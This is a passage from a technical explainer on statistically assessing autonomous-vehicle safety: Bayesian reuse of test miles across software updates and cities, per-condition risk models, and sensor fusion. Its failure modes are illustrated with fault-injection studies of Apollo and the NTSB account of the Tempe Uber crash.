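That calculation also needs priors. A uniform prior gives the sensor that never missed a pedestrian in 1,000 encounters a miss probability of 1 in 1,002. With the Jeffreys prior, the prediction for the whole system would fall from 11 to about 5.7 failures per million. The choice of prior is a much smaller problem here than for road deaths, because engineers can measure an individual sensor's misses directly. The bigger risk is in the network's links, since the network treats the three sensors' misses as independent and a common cause would make its prediction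 too low.

Strigini considers such bottom-up models excellent for guiding design but less trustworthy for predicting the safety of a complex system, because they require accurate knowledge of too many things. A closed-box test takes far more miles but avoids that problem, since whatever the engineers failed to understand is present in the car while it drives.

Engineers can also use the two methods in sequence. They could use the network to estimate how likely the car is to meet its target, lower that figure to allow for mistakes in the network, and use the result as t. Road miles would then test the whole car, including the links. A traffic-jam system like BMW's is a good candidate because it handles few situations, which makes the network easier to check. For a robotaxi in a busy city, the allowance for mistakes might be so large that little of the 90 percent would remain.

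## Reusing miles after the software, the city or the weather changes

Conservative Bayesian inference counts miles driven by the car being assessed, on roads like those it will use. Few fleets have a long record of such miles. Waymo's totals cover many software versions, and its mix of cities keeps changing. According to InsideEVs, Phoenix accounted for 31.1 million of Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, or 55 percent. By June 2026, Phoenix's share was 34 percent.

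A company that discarded its record at every update might never reach the 69 million death-free miles in the earlier example, but keeping the whole record assumes that no update has made the car worse. Other industries face the same choice. Zhao and colleagues point to American rules for medical devices, which accept a product that is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, and to a similar principle on European railways. An assessor can estimate how confident to be that the updated car is equivalent to the old one, and use that to work out how many of the old miles to count.

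### A belief that the new version is no worse

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to two unknown failure rates, one for the old case and one for the new. The same mathematics applies whether the new case is an updated car in the same city or the same car in a new city.

The assessor keeps the earlier beliefs about the old case: confidence t that its rate is at most the target e, and a floor of 10<sup>-15</sup>. To these the assessor adds φ, the confidence that the new rate is no higher than the old one. The worst prior that fits these beliefs has three possibilities:

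- Both versions only just meet the target, with probability t + φ − 1.
- Both are slightly worse than the claimed bound p, with probability 1 − t.
- The old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than p, with probability 1 − φ.

Suppose the old version has driven m miles without a death. Leaving out the floor, which is too low to matter here, the new version needs

n = (ln[c((1 − t)exp(−mp) + 1 − φ) / ((1 − c)(t + φ − 1))] + me) / (p − e)

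death-free miles to reach confidence c. If φ is 100 percent, this becomes the one-variable formula with old and new miles added together.

As before, the table assumes 90 percent confidence that the old version is a hundred times as safe as human drivers, and the claim at 95 percent confidence is that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Old death-free miles | New miles needed, φ = 100% | φ = 99% | φ = 80% |
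|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
| 358 million | 0 | 0 | 161 million |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 167 million |
| 20 billion | 0 | 59 million | 359 million |

If the old version has driven 69 million miles and the assessor has a 1 percent doubt that the update is at least as good, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own. With a 20 percent doubt, it needs 177 million (Zhao and colleagues give around 170 million). That is far more than the old version needed, even though the assessor thinks the new one is probably at least as good.

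Doubt about the old version and doubt about the update add up, so 10 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second leave only 70 percent confidence in the new version. Old miles can reduce the first doubt but not the second, because an almost perfect old version would produce a spotless record whatever the update did. At 80 percent confidence in the update, even an unlimited number of old miles reduces the new miles required by at most about 33 million.

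Small doubts also add up over a series of updates. Suppose a company releases ten updates after its 69 million miles, and an assessor is 99 percent sure that each is no worse than the version before it. In the worst case, the assessor can be only 90 percent sure that the tenth is no worse than the original, and the new miles needed rise from 19 million to 117 million.

### When more old miles make things worse

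In the last column of the table, the number of new miles required falls until the old version has driven 358 million miles, then rises by about one for every 99 additional old miles. With 99 percent confidence in the update, the company needs no new miles if the old version has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles, but it needs some again above that range.

Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. A car that only just meets the target has an 11 percent chance of driving 20 billion miles without a death, while an almost perfect car would almost always do so. The long record therefore moves belief toward an almost perfect old version, and the worst prior pairs that version with a bad new one. The new car hasn't changed, and this pairing is possible only because the assessor never said that an excellent old version makes a dangerous new one less likely.

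The problem disappears if the assessor can also rule out that the update made the car more than ten times as dangerous. If the old version met the target, the updated version is then still safer than human drivers. With 80 percent confidence in the update and 69 million old miles, the requirement falls from 177 million new miles to about 64 million, and additional old miles always help.

That belief is hard to justify for learned software, even if the backup system stays the same. Suppose the old software creates 100 dangerous situations per million miles and the backup resolves 99 percent of them, leaving one unresolved. If new software creates only 50, but of a kind the backup resolves 96 percent of the time, two are left unresolved. The car is then twice as dangerous even though the driving software has improved.

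An assessor might prefer to ignore the old miles and judge the new version only on its own. This would take 69 million miles if the assessor began with 90 percent confidence that the new version meets the target. Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, and that the comparison is uneven because their theorem includes no direct belief about the new version. If the engineering evidence behind the 90 percent also applies to the new version, the assessor should say so and use both that evidence and the old miles.

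### Counting winter driving toward summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) includes such a direct belief in its example of a car that drives in the same city, first in winter and then in summer. For each season, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 percent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

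After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they report a guaranteed confidence of 84.4 percent with no winter evidence and 89.9 percent with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. By their comparison, those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off because winter driving cannot resolve the 10 percent doubt about whether summer is worse than winter.

The confidence figures look too high. The paper omits the proof, and the one-variable formula gives 82.7 percent for the starting point. At least one prior that fits all the stated beliefs gives only about 85 percent after the 1,000 winter scenarios, so the guaranteed confidence cannot be 89.9 percent. The exchange rate is therefore best taken as an illustration. The plots end at 1,000 winter scenarios, but with enough winter driving the confidence would eventually fall here too, because the stated beliefs allow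 a car that is perfect in winter but bad in summer.

The 90 percent comes from weather and traffic statistics, in which adverse scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving. Those shares support the belief but don't determine the exact figure. If the car fails ten times as often in adverse scenarios as in ordinary ones in both seasons, summer is about 20 percent safer. But if the adverse summer scenarios are mostly low sun, which blinds the cameras and raises the summer ratio from ten to thirty, summer is about 60 percent more dangerous than winter.

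### One failure rate or five

The sun example depends on knowing how the car performs in each condition, and a single failure rate doesn't show that. Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that assessors should stop using single rates for this reason. Popov instead divides the ODD into conditions, each with its own failure rate and share of the driving. The overall risk is found by multiplying each condition's failure rate by its share and adding the results.

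Popov's invented example has five conditions and a very dangerous car. The prior for the worst condition is equivalent to two crashes in 301 miles, which gives an expected risk of 2/301, or 6.64 crashes per 1,000 miles. After another 127 miles without a crash, the expected risk falls to 2/428, or 4.67 per 1,000 miles. The assessor's belief about exposure carries as much weight as 100 miles of earlier driving, split 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10 among the conditions. Five test cars then drive 500 miles in total without a crash. The table shows results recalculated from these priors, because some of Popov's printed values are wrong.

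| Condition | Expected share before | Share of test miles | Expected share after | Crashes per 1,000 miles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 6.64 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 10% | 24.6% | 22.2% | 2.49 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 40% | 21.8% | 24.8% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 30% | 15.2% | 17.7% | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 10% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 2.49 | 2.15 |
| Overall | | | | 2.29 | 2.45 |

After 500 miles without a crash, the estimated risk falls in every condition, but the overall estimate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 crashes per 1,000 miles. This happens because the test cars did a quarter of their driving in the worst condition, which more than doubles the model's estimate of how often the public's cars will encounter it. In a model with a single crash rate, the same miles would only lower the estimate.

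Popov also uses the example to argue against conservative Bayesian inference. Before the test, the probability that the overall risk is below 3 crashes per 1,000 miles is 82 percent. Afterwards, the five-condition model gives 76 percent, and Popov reports 93 percent for the conservative method. The 93 percent is wrong because the calculation treats the 82 percent as confidence in a rate of 1 per 1,000 rather than 3. Applied correctly, the conservative method leaves the confidence at 82 percent. This is still above 76 percent, so Popov is right that the method gives the most pessimistic conclusion for a fixed mix of conditions but doesn't protect against a change in the mix.

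### Should test miles change the expected exposure?

In Popov's example, the estimate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 only because the exposure changes. The first figure uses the original expected shares, and the second uses the new ones. If the original shares are used throughout, the 500 clean miles lower the estimate from 2.29 to 1.95. If the new shares are used throughout, the same miles lower it from 3.06 to 2.45.

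Updating the shares makes sense if the test miles are a fair sample of future driving. A robotaxi service that already carries passengers throughout its ODD provides nearly such a sample, at least over a full year. A test program usually does not, because the company chooses where and when to drive. Engineers may spend a week in heavy rain to learn about rain, but those miles can't be used to estimate how often passengers will travel in it.

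Estimating exposure from test miles also gives companies an incentive to avoid difficult roads, because doing so could make their cars look safer. Popov warns about this kind of misleading test. Suppose Popov's cars had driven all 500 miles in condition 3, the easiest. The model would then put 90 percent of future driving in that condition, and its estimate would fall by almost half, to 1.19. If the share of each condition were held fixed, the estimate would fall only to 2.16.

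The shares should therefore usually come from other sources, such as traffic counts, weather records and passengers' trips. Popov's model allows this. If the belief about exposure were weighted as 100,000 miles instead of 100, the 500 test miles would barely change it, and the estimate would fall to 1.95.

Because the model keeps exposure separate from crash rates, it can also be used to estimate risk in a new city. Two of the mixes Popov defines differ only in the shares of conditions 1 and 3, which are 10 and 40 percent in one city and 40 and 10 percent in the other. With the updated rates, the same car has an expected 1.97 crashes per 1,000 miles in the first city and 3.00 in the second. Condition 1 accounts for 62 percent of the risk in the second city, so additional testing should start with that condition.

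The drawback is that each condition needs its own evidence. Popov assumes that miles driven in one condition provide no information about the others, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, since one software fault can cause crashes in several conditions. Using a single rate is the opposite extreme, in effect counting every mile as if the car had driven it in all the conditions at once. The right approach is presumably somewhere between the two, but nobody has a well-tested way to determine where. For deaths, full separation is impractical. If rain makes up 2 percent of driving, a company would have to drive 13.75 billion miles in all to collect 275 million in the rain.

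### Measuring how well a test matches real driving

A company can directly check whether its mix of test conditions matches real-world driving. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into 32 combinations of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, and compares each combination's share of the tests with its share of real-world driving. One of its measures, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. A distance of 0.05 means that no combination or group of combinations is over- or underrepresented in the tests by more than five percentage points.

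Real-world shares are estimates, so the method gives a range of distances. It combines observed counts with a prior whose weight can vary, between 5 and 20 observations in the paper's example. If the range is wide, the company should collect more data about real traffic before relying on the comparison.

Their example uses 1,600 synthetic scenarios that deliberately include extra bad weather, city streets and night driving, yet the reported distance from real-world traffic is only 0.001 to 0.005. The distance seems to be this small because the test scenarios also serve as the real-world observations, since the reported values fit a calculation done that way. A suite with the extra weights they describe is about 0.11 from the assumed traffic when the two are compared directly. They list the shared origin of test and real-world data as a problem for future work. A company should keep the two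 kinds of data separate, for example by taking the real-world shares from cars that had no part in the test.

A small distance between test conditions and later use can still produce a large error in the estimated risk, even if the distance is measured correctly. Suppose rain makes up 2 percent of test miles and 4 percent of later use, a distance of 0.02. If the car crashes a hundred times as often in rain as on dry roads, its overall crash rate in use will be two-thirds higher than in the test. The categories can also hide differences. If rain and fog both count as "adverse weather", the measured distance can be zero even when the test had no fog and later use does.

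A company that records test results by condition can test difficult conditions heavily and then weight the results by how often those conditions occur in use, so the test does not have to resemble real driving. This requires detailed logs, such as the one Salako and Muhammad describe, which records the software version and the conditions for every decision by a runtime monitor. An assessor can then select, for example, decisions by version 5.2 at intersections with traffic lights, in the city, on dry days, at 10 to 15 meters per second. The method has a precedent in an American field trial of connected cars, where analysts watched synchronized video afterwards and added the weather, lighting and type of road to the records.

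### How Waymo carries evidence forward

Waymo does not publish a value for φ. It says it uses the same readiness review for new software, new territory and new vehicle models. The review covers a specific combination of vehicle, ODD, location and fleet size, so approval in one city does not automatically extend to another.

Old miles affect the assessment of a new release mainly through its predicted crash rate. Favarò and colleagues write that reviewers compare a new release's predicted crashes with those of earlier releases and trace the differences to particular engineering changes. This gives some support to the argument that the new release is no worse than earlier ones, because a known cause for an improvement is better evidence than a falling crash rate alone.

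In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo says it compares the car's driving in a new city with a "proven baseline", then refines the software where local conditions require it. The company says these local differences are becoming fewer with every city. Waymo is more cautious with a new vehicle. When it began putting its system into the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it returned to driving with a specialist on board, even though the system was already carrying passengers in other cars.

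Comparisons after release can catch a large mistake quickly. The whole fleet drives about 25 million miles in six or seven weeks and, at its reported rate, would have about 17 injury crashes over that distance. An update that doubled the risk would raise that number to about 34, which would be hard to miss, but a 20 percent increase would raise it only to about 20, well within normal variation. Changes in the rate of fatal crashes would be undetectable over such a short distance.

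It is difficult to justify 99 percent confidence that an update is harmless from past updates alone. Under the rule for track records that Littlewood and Strigini used, the company would need 98 earlier updates in a row that it knew had done no harm. The two-variable theorem is also hard to apply to Waymo's record, because it covers only death-free miles and at least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo's cars.

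Sometimes little of the evidence from one city applies in another. The Baltimore Banner reports that Waymo's cars in Baltimore will encounter snow and ice, which they have not faced in Phoenix or Austin, along with potholes and old, narrow streets. In a model like Popov's, the miles from those two cities would not change the estimate for snow. A company can keep its cars off the road when it snows, which removes snow from the ODD, or it can test in snow.

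## How camera, lidar and radar outputs are fused and how fusion fails

Falling snow can scatter a lidar's laser pulses and cover a camera's lens, but it interferes much less with radar. A car with all three sensors may therefore keep detecting objects in weather that would disable one of them, if its software combines their data correctly.

### What each sensor measures

The table is based mainly on *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of what can go wrong with each sensor.

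| Sensor | What it measures well | What it measures badly | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Color, brightness and fine detail | Distance, which software has to estimate from the images | Darkness, glare, low sun, fog, drops or dirt on the lens |
| Lidar | Distance and shape, from the travel time of laser pulses | Color and texture | Fog, rain, snow, dirt or ice on its window, very dark surfaces, pulses from other lidars |
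| Radar | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | Fine detail | Echoes that bounce off several surfaces and create false objects, dirt or water on its cover, signals from other radars |

The sensors also differ in resolution. Possenti and colleagues use recordings from a research car whose camera has 2,448 pixels across an 81-degree view. A pedestrian half a meter wide and 100 meters away would appear about nine pixels wide. The car's lidar takes a reading every 0.2 degrees, so only one or two readings would fall across the pedestrian's width. Its radar scans in steps of 0.9 degrees, each about 1.6 meters wide at that distance, so a pedestrian standing beside a parked car could look like part of the car.

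Cameras, lidar and radar measure different things, so each can only partly replace the others. Neither lidar nor radar can read the color of a traffic light, so a car with all three sensors still depends on its cameras for that. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that redundancy should be measured by which capabilities and failures it covers, not by how many sensors the car has.

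### From separate readings to one object

Suppose a car is driving toward a pedestrian at 20 meters per second, or about 45 mph. The software has to combine several sensors' readings of the pedestrian into one object with one position and speed.

Fusion starts by aligning the sensor readings in time. The lidar on the research car completes ten scans a second and the radar four, so their latest readings can be up to a quarter of a second apart. The car travels 5 meters in that time. The software uses timestamps and the car's own motion to shift all the readings to the same moment. If a timestamp is wrong by a tenth of a second, the pedestrian's position is wrong by 2 meters.

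Fusion also depends on the exact position and direction of each sensor, which engineers measure during calibration. A camera that has since turned by one degree will place a pedestrian 50 meters away almost 0.9 meters to one side, which can be the difference between the curb and the lane. A sensor can turn suddenly after a hard knock or slowly from vibration. Possenti and colleagues consider slow drift especially dangerous because the car keeps driving while its sensors' measurements gradually diverge.

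Next, the software matches detections that belong to the same object. A simple rule might treat two detections as one object if they are less than 2 meters apart. The timing error along the road and the calibration error across it would together put the camera and lidar detections of the same pedestrian about 2.2 meters apart. The software would then list two people, each detected by only one sensor. A larger distance limit would avoid this mistake but could merge two people walking side by side into one.

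After matching the detections from different sensors, the software merges them. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes several common rules for doing this. An OR rule accepts an object if any sensor detects it, so it misses few objects but lets every false detection through. An AND rule requires all the sensors to agree, which removes most false detections, but the system can miss a real pedestrian if one sensor is blinded. Voting rules, such as two out of three, fall in between.

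A common method for combining position estimates gives more weight to the more accurate sensor. If the camera puts a pedestrian at 44 meters with a typical error of 2 meters, and the lidar puts them at 40 meters with a typical error of 0.2 meters, the method gives the lidar a hundred times as much weight and produces an estimate of 40.04 meters. This works well while the lidar is accurate, but if a knock has shifted its readings by 3 meters, the combined estimate will be off by almost 3 meters too, because the weighting still uses an error of 0.2 meters.

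Finally, the software tracks the object over time. A Kalman filter, the standard tool, predicts where the object will be at the next reading, then corrects that prediction with the new measurements. Tracking lets the car estimate the speed of an object that its radar has not measured. Someone walking at 1.4 meters per second moves only 14 centimeters between lidar scans, which is less than the lidar's error in this example, so the software needs a series of positions to estimate the person's speed.

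### Merging two detections with Bayes' rule

The software can also merge probabilities. Suppose a crosswalk has a pedestrian on it 10 percent of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9 before any sensor data arrive. The camera software reports a pedestrian in 90 percent of scenes with a pedestrian and 5 percent of scenes without one. Under Bayes' rule, its report multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18. The lidar software detects 80 percent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 4 percent of empty scenes, so its report multiplies the odds by 20. If both report a pedestrian, the odds rise to 360 to 9, or 40 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 percent.

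Multiplying 18 by 20 assumes that the two sensors err independently, so both would raise a false alarm in only 0.2 percent of empty scenes. If life-size figures outside shops can trigger both sensors, raising the rate of joint false alarms to 1 percent of empty scenes, the two reports multiply the odds by only 72, and the probability falls to 89 percent.

Wrongly assuming that the two sensors fail independently is more dangerous when neither reports anything. If their misses are independent, 2 percent of pedestrians go undetected by both sensors, and the probability that somebody is there falls to 0.24 percent. If fog makes the sensors miss the same pedestrians, so that 8 percent go undetected by both, the true probability is 0.97 percent, about four times as high. Software that assumes independence would calculate 0.24 percent in both cases.

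Successive images from one camera cause the same problem. Three consecutive reports of a person would raise the probability that one is present to 99.8 percent if the reports were independent, but a camera system that mistakes a cardboard figure for a person in one image will probably do so again a tenth of a second later.

### Raw data, learned features or object lists

Software can merge sensor data before, during or after the search for objects.

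| What the software merges | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Combines lidar points with camera pixels before looking for objects | Keeps all the information | Needs very exact timing and calibration |
| Learned features | Neural networks turn each sensor's data into intermediate numbers, and another network merges these and outputs objects | Can combine weak evidence from several sensors | Produces no separate object list for each sensor |
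| Object lists | Each sensor's software finds objects by itself, and further software merges the lists | Engineers can compare the lists | Each sensor's software may discard weak evidence before the merger |

Suppose the camera data and the lidar data each suggest a pedestrian with 40 percent confidence, and the software for each sensor reports only objects above 50 percent. A system that merges object lists would miss the pedestrian, because neither list would include one. A network that merges features could combine the evidence from both sensors and report the pedestrian.

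A drawback of a network that merges features from several sensors is that it has no separate perception channels. A perception channel is one sensor type, or a group of sensors, together with the software that turns its data into detected objects. With separate channels, engineers can count how often the camera channel misses a pedestrian and how often the lidar channel misses the same one. A network that merges features may output a pedestrian detection with a score of 0.93 but no indication of which sensor's data supported it. Engineers can disconnect the lidar and run the network again, but that measures how well the network performs without lidar, not how much it relied on lidar to detect that pedestrian.

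A detection score of 0.93 is a probability only if about 93 percent of detections with that score are real, and training a network to find objects doesn't guarantee this. Scores that are accurate by day may be too high at night. In the crosswalk example, suppose the camera's false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 20 percent after dark. Its report should then multiply the odds by 4.5 instead of 18. The probability that two reports are both wrong rises from 2.4 to 9 percent, but software that uses the daytime figures will still calculate 2.4 percent.

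A network can also come to depend on one sensor. Training rewards correct detections, so if lidar alone is enough to locate most objects, the network gains little by learning to locate them from camera images. Developers can counter this by randomly withholding a sensor's data during training. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a network trained this way. Its main score, mean average precision (mAP), rewards a detector for finding real objects and penalizes it for false ones. The network keeps 85.2 percent of its normal score without cameras and 67.3 percent without lidar. The score doesn't give extra weight to a missed pedestrian directly in front of the car, so it can't support the paper's conclusion that the network preserves essential safety margins.

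Older fusion networks can fail altogether when they lose a sensor. According to *CrossRay3D* (2025), TransFusion stops working without lidar, and SparseFusion stops working if either the cameras or the lidar are completely unavailable. The paper's own detector still reaches an mAP of 70.6 percent without cameras.

### Faults that leave the sensor running

The car can usually detect the complete loss of a sensor because the data stop. Damage or misalignment is harder to detect because the sensor keeps sending data that look normal.

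Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how well fusion copes with such faults in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that merges camera and lidar data. For each of 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, they ran Apollo through 100 simulated traffic scenarios with and without the fault. A search program adjusted the details of each fault, such as how far the sensor had turned, to find versions that made Apollo drive unsafely in scenarios it handled safely without the fault. The table gives average results over ten repetitions.

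| Fault | Unsafe scenarios out of 100, camera fault | Unsafe scenarios out of 100, lidar fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 |

A misaligned camera had little effect on Apollo, because the system could use lidar to correct object positions. It had no similar way to correct for a misaligned lidar. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo uses lidar data directly to locate and avoid obstacles, while the camera mainly helps identify them. A broken camera lens still caused failures in 34 scenarios, mostly when nearby objects changed their motion.

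Some camera faults led to errors that lidar could not correct. When a fault gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo mistook a green traffic light for red and stopped. When the tint was yellowish, it mistook a yellow light for green and drove through.

These results are a good measure of the difference between the sensors, since both went through the same kind of search, but they are not crash probabilities. The search targeted the most harmful version of each fault, and random versions caused fewer failures. The "unsafe" scenarios also include ones where the car blocked another road user or failed to reach its destination, so some may have ended with the car standing still.

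Tian and colleagues then repeated a sample of the failures with a real car running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, they reproduced 82 percent of the failures from a turned lidar and 60 percent of those from a partly covered camera lens. The rate was highest, at 92 percent, when they shone a powerful flashlight at both sensors, because neither could make up for the other. Researchers have also misled several sensors at once through deliberate attacks.

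Possenti and colleagues cover a wider range of faults, including radar faults. They sort them by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, and provide 94 routines for adding faults to recorded data. Some faults are hard to notice. If a camera's driver program crashes, the car may keep receiving the last good image, so a street that was empty before the crash still looks empty. In one combined fault, a small crack lets moisture into a lens, and the condensation scatters light in ways that neither problem would cause alone. This fault involves both a malfunction and weather, so it falls between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The routines show what the corrupted data look like, but Possenti and colleagues did not measure how many objects a perception system misses as a result.

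They also point out that fusion can hide a fault without identifying the sensor responsible. The Apollo results show how this could happen. A car whose camera has turned out of alignment may drive normally for months because lidar corrects the errors. Its safety case would still be based on two working sensors, and the lack of a backup might become apparent only when the lidar also failed.

### Which perception errors lead to collisions

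Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, changed the information that perception passes to the planning software, leaving out the sensors themselves. Their simulated car crossed an intersection without traffic lights as other vehicles drove across its path. They compared 8,695 normal crossings with 9,661 in which they had added an error. In the normal crossings, the car collided about 1 percent of the time and came within 8.6 meters of the nearest vehicle on average.

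| Error | Collision odds compared with normal | Reduction in closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times | 1.4 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 times | 1.9 m |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.5 times | 1.7 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times | 1.6 m |
| Delayed information | 1.8 times | 1.1 m |
| Positions shifted in a straight line | 1.5 times (could be chance) | 1.5 m |

A safety-critical miss, typically a missed vehicle, makes a dangerous situation look safe, while a safety-critical ghost, typically a phantom vehicle, makes a safe situation look dangerous. Ghosts make the car more cautious, but here they more than doubled the odds of a collision, presumably because a car that brakes for nothing can stop in the path of real traffic. An OR rule passes on every false detection, so it creates a safety risk as well as discomfort.

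The exact ratios apply only to this intersection, and the same perception errors could easily rank in a different order if tested on another street. Rotating all positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the collision odds by seven, while rotating them to the left had no clear effect. When the error concerned the third vehicle in the line of crossing traffic, the odds fell to about a quarter of normal.

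### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Companies disagree about which sensors a driverless car needs. Waymo's sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The previous one had 29 cameras, five lidars and the same number of radars. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021 and bases its driving software on cameras. The two companies' software is otherwise similar in design.

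Cameras are cheap, people drive mainly by sight, and a camera-only car has no lidar to keep aligned with its cameras. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to use when they disagree.

Some evidence supports Musk's argument. In the Apollo tests, a lidar turned out of alignment caused failures in 95 of 100 scenarios, and a car without lidar can't have that fault. *RAF* (2026) also reports that adding cameras to systems that already merged lidar and radar consistently improved detection in normal weather but sometimes worsened it in bad weather, because rain or snow on the lens added misleading data.

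The same experiments provide stronger evidence for using several kinds of sensor. In bad weather, a system that used cameras and radar scored 41.5 out of 100 for locating objects, and adding lidar raised the score to 66.4. The camera, which a camera-only car depends on entirely, was the sensor that sometimes made detection worse. *RAF* proposes to resolve the disagreement by estimating how reliable each sensor's data are and giving less weight to the unreliable ones, which made the fused systems less sensitive to corrupted camera images.

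Some designs leave out lidar but keep radar. *M^3Detection* (2025) combines cameras with 4D radar, which measures an object's height above the road as well as its direction, distance and speed. If glare briefly blinds the camera, the network uses earlier images and radar data to keep tracking objects it had already found. This should help, but earlier images can't show a pedestrian who steps into the road during the glare. Radar has to detect that person, and its returns from distant objects can be sparse or missing.

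These scores don't show whether a camera-only car can be safe enough. A network built for lidar may do worse without it than one designed for cameras from the start, so the *MambaFusion* result probably understates what cameras can do. A camera-only car can also slow down or stop when it can't see well, although direct sun may blind it with little warning. But its safety case needs evidence that the camera system can measure distance accurately and detect when it is blinded, because the car has no other type of sensor to catch those errors.

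### How the Tempe car lost track of a pedestrian

The Uber SUV that struck Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had one lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip. The NTSB's final report gives the following timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
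| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
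| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The first problem was that the software failed to match the radar and lidar detections of Herzberg. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine, which made the radar's estimate useless.

Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer use them to predict her path. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Herzberg was crossing the road throughout, so a line through her earlier positions would have led into the SUV's path. The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block only if it kept identifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never did so, according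 to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

Losing this history delayed the software's response until the SUV could no longer stop in time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was still about 50 meters away. Uber capped the system's braking at 7 meters per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up, so the SUV needed about 42 meters to stop from its speed of 45 mph. The software first placed Herzberg partly in the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when less than 30 meters remained.

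When the system then detected an emergency, it held back from braking for another second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. The system then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision.

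Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. It told the NTSB that in a simulation with the crash data, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 meters away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also included other changes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

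Volvo's own emergency braking system could have served as a separate perception channel with its own access to the brakes, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so that both could run at the same time.

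## Whether redundant sensors reduce the testing needed

Volvo's emergency braking was off when Uber's SUV hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Had it been on, the SUV would have hit her at full speed only if both Uber's software and Volvo's had failed. Suppose two such perception channels each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Engineers could then support that rate by testing each channel on about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss, instead of testing the whole car on 300 million.

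### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has made the best-known version of this argument. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and assume the public will expect machines to do a thousand times better. Testing the whole sensing system against that target would take more than a billion hours, which they compare to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

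One proposal is to use three subsystems, each engineered separately and based on a different technology. Each subsystem judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A safety-critical error therefore requires at least two subsystems to miss the same danger or to report one that isn't there, called a ghost. Ghosts matter because a car that brakes hard for no reason at high speed can be hit from behind. If a report from any one subsystem were enough to make the car react (an OR rule), three subsystems with one ghost each per 100,000 hours would together produce one about every 33,000 hours.

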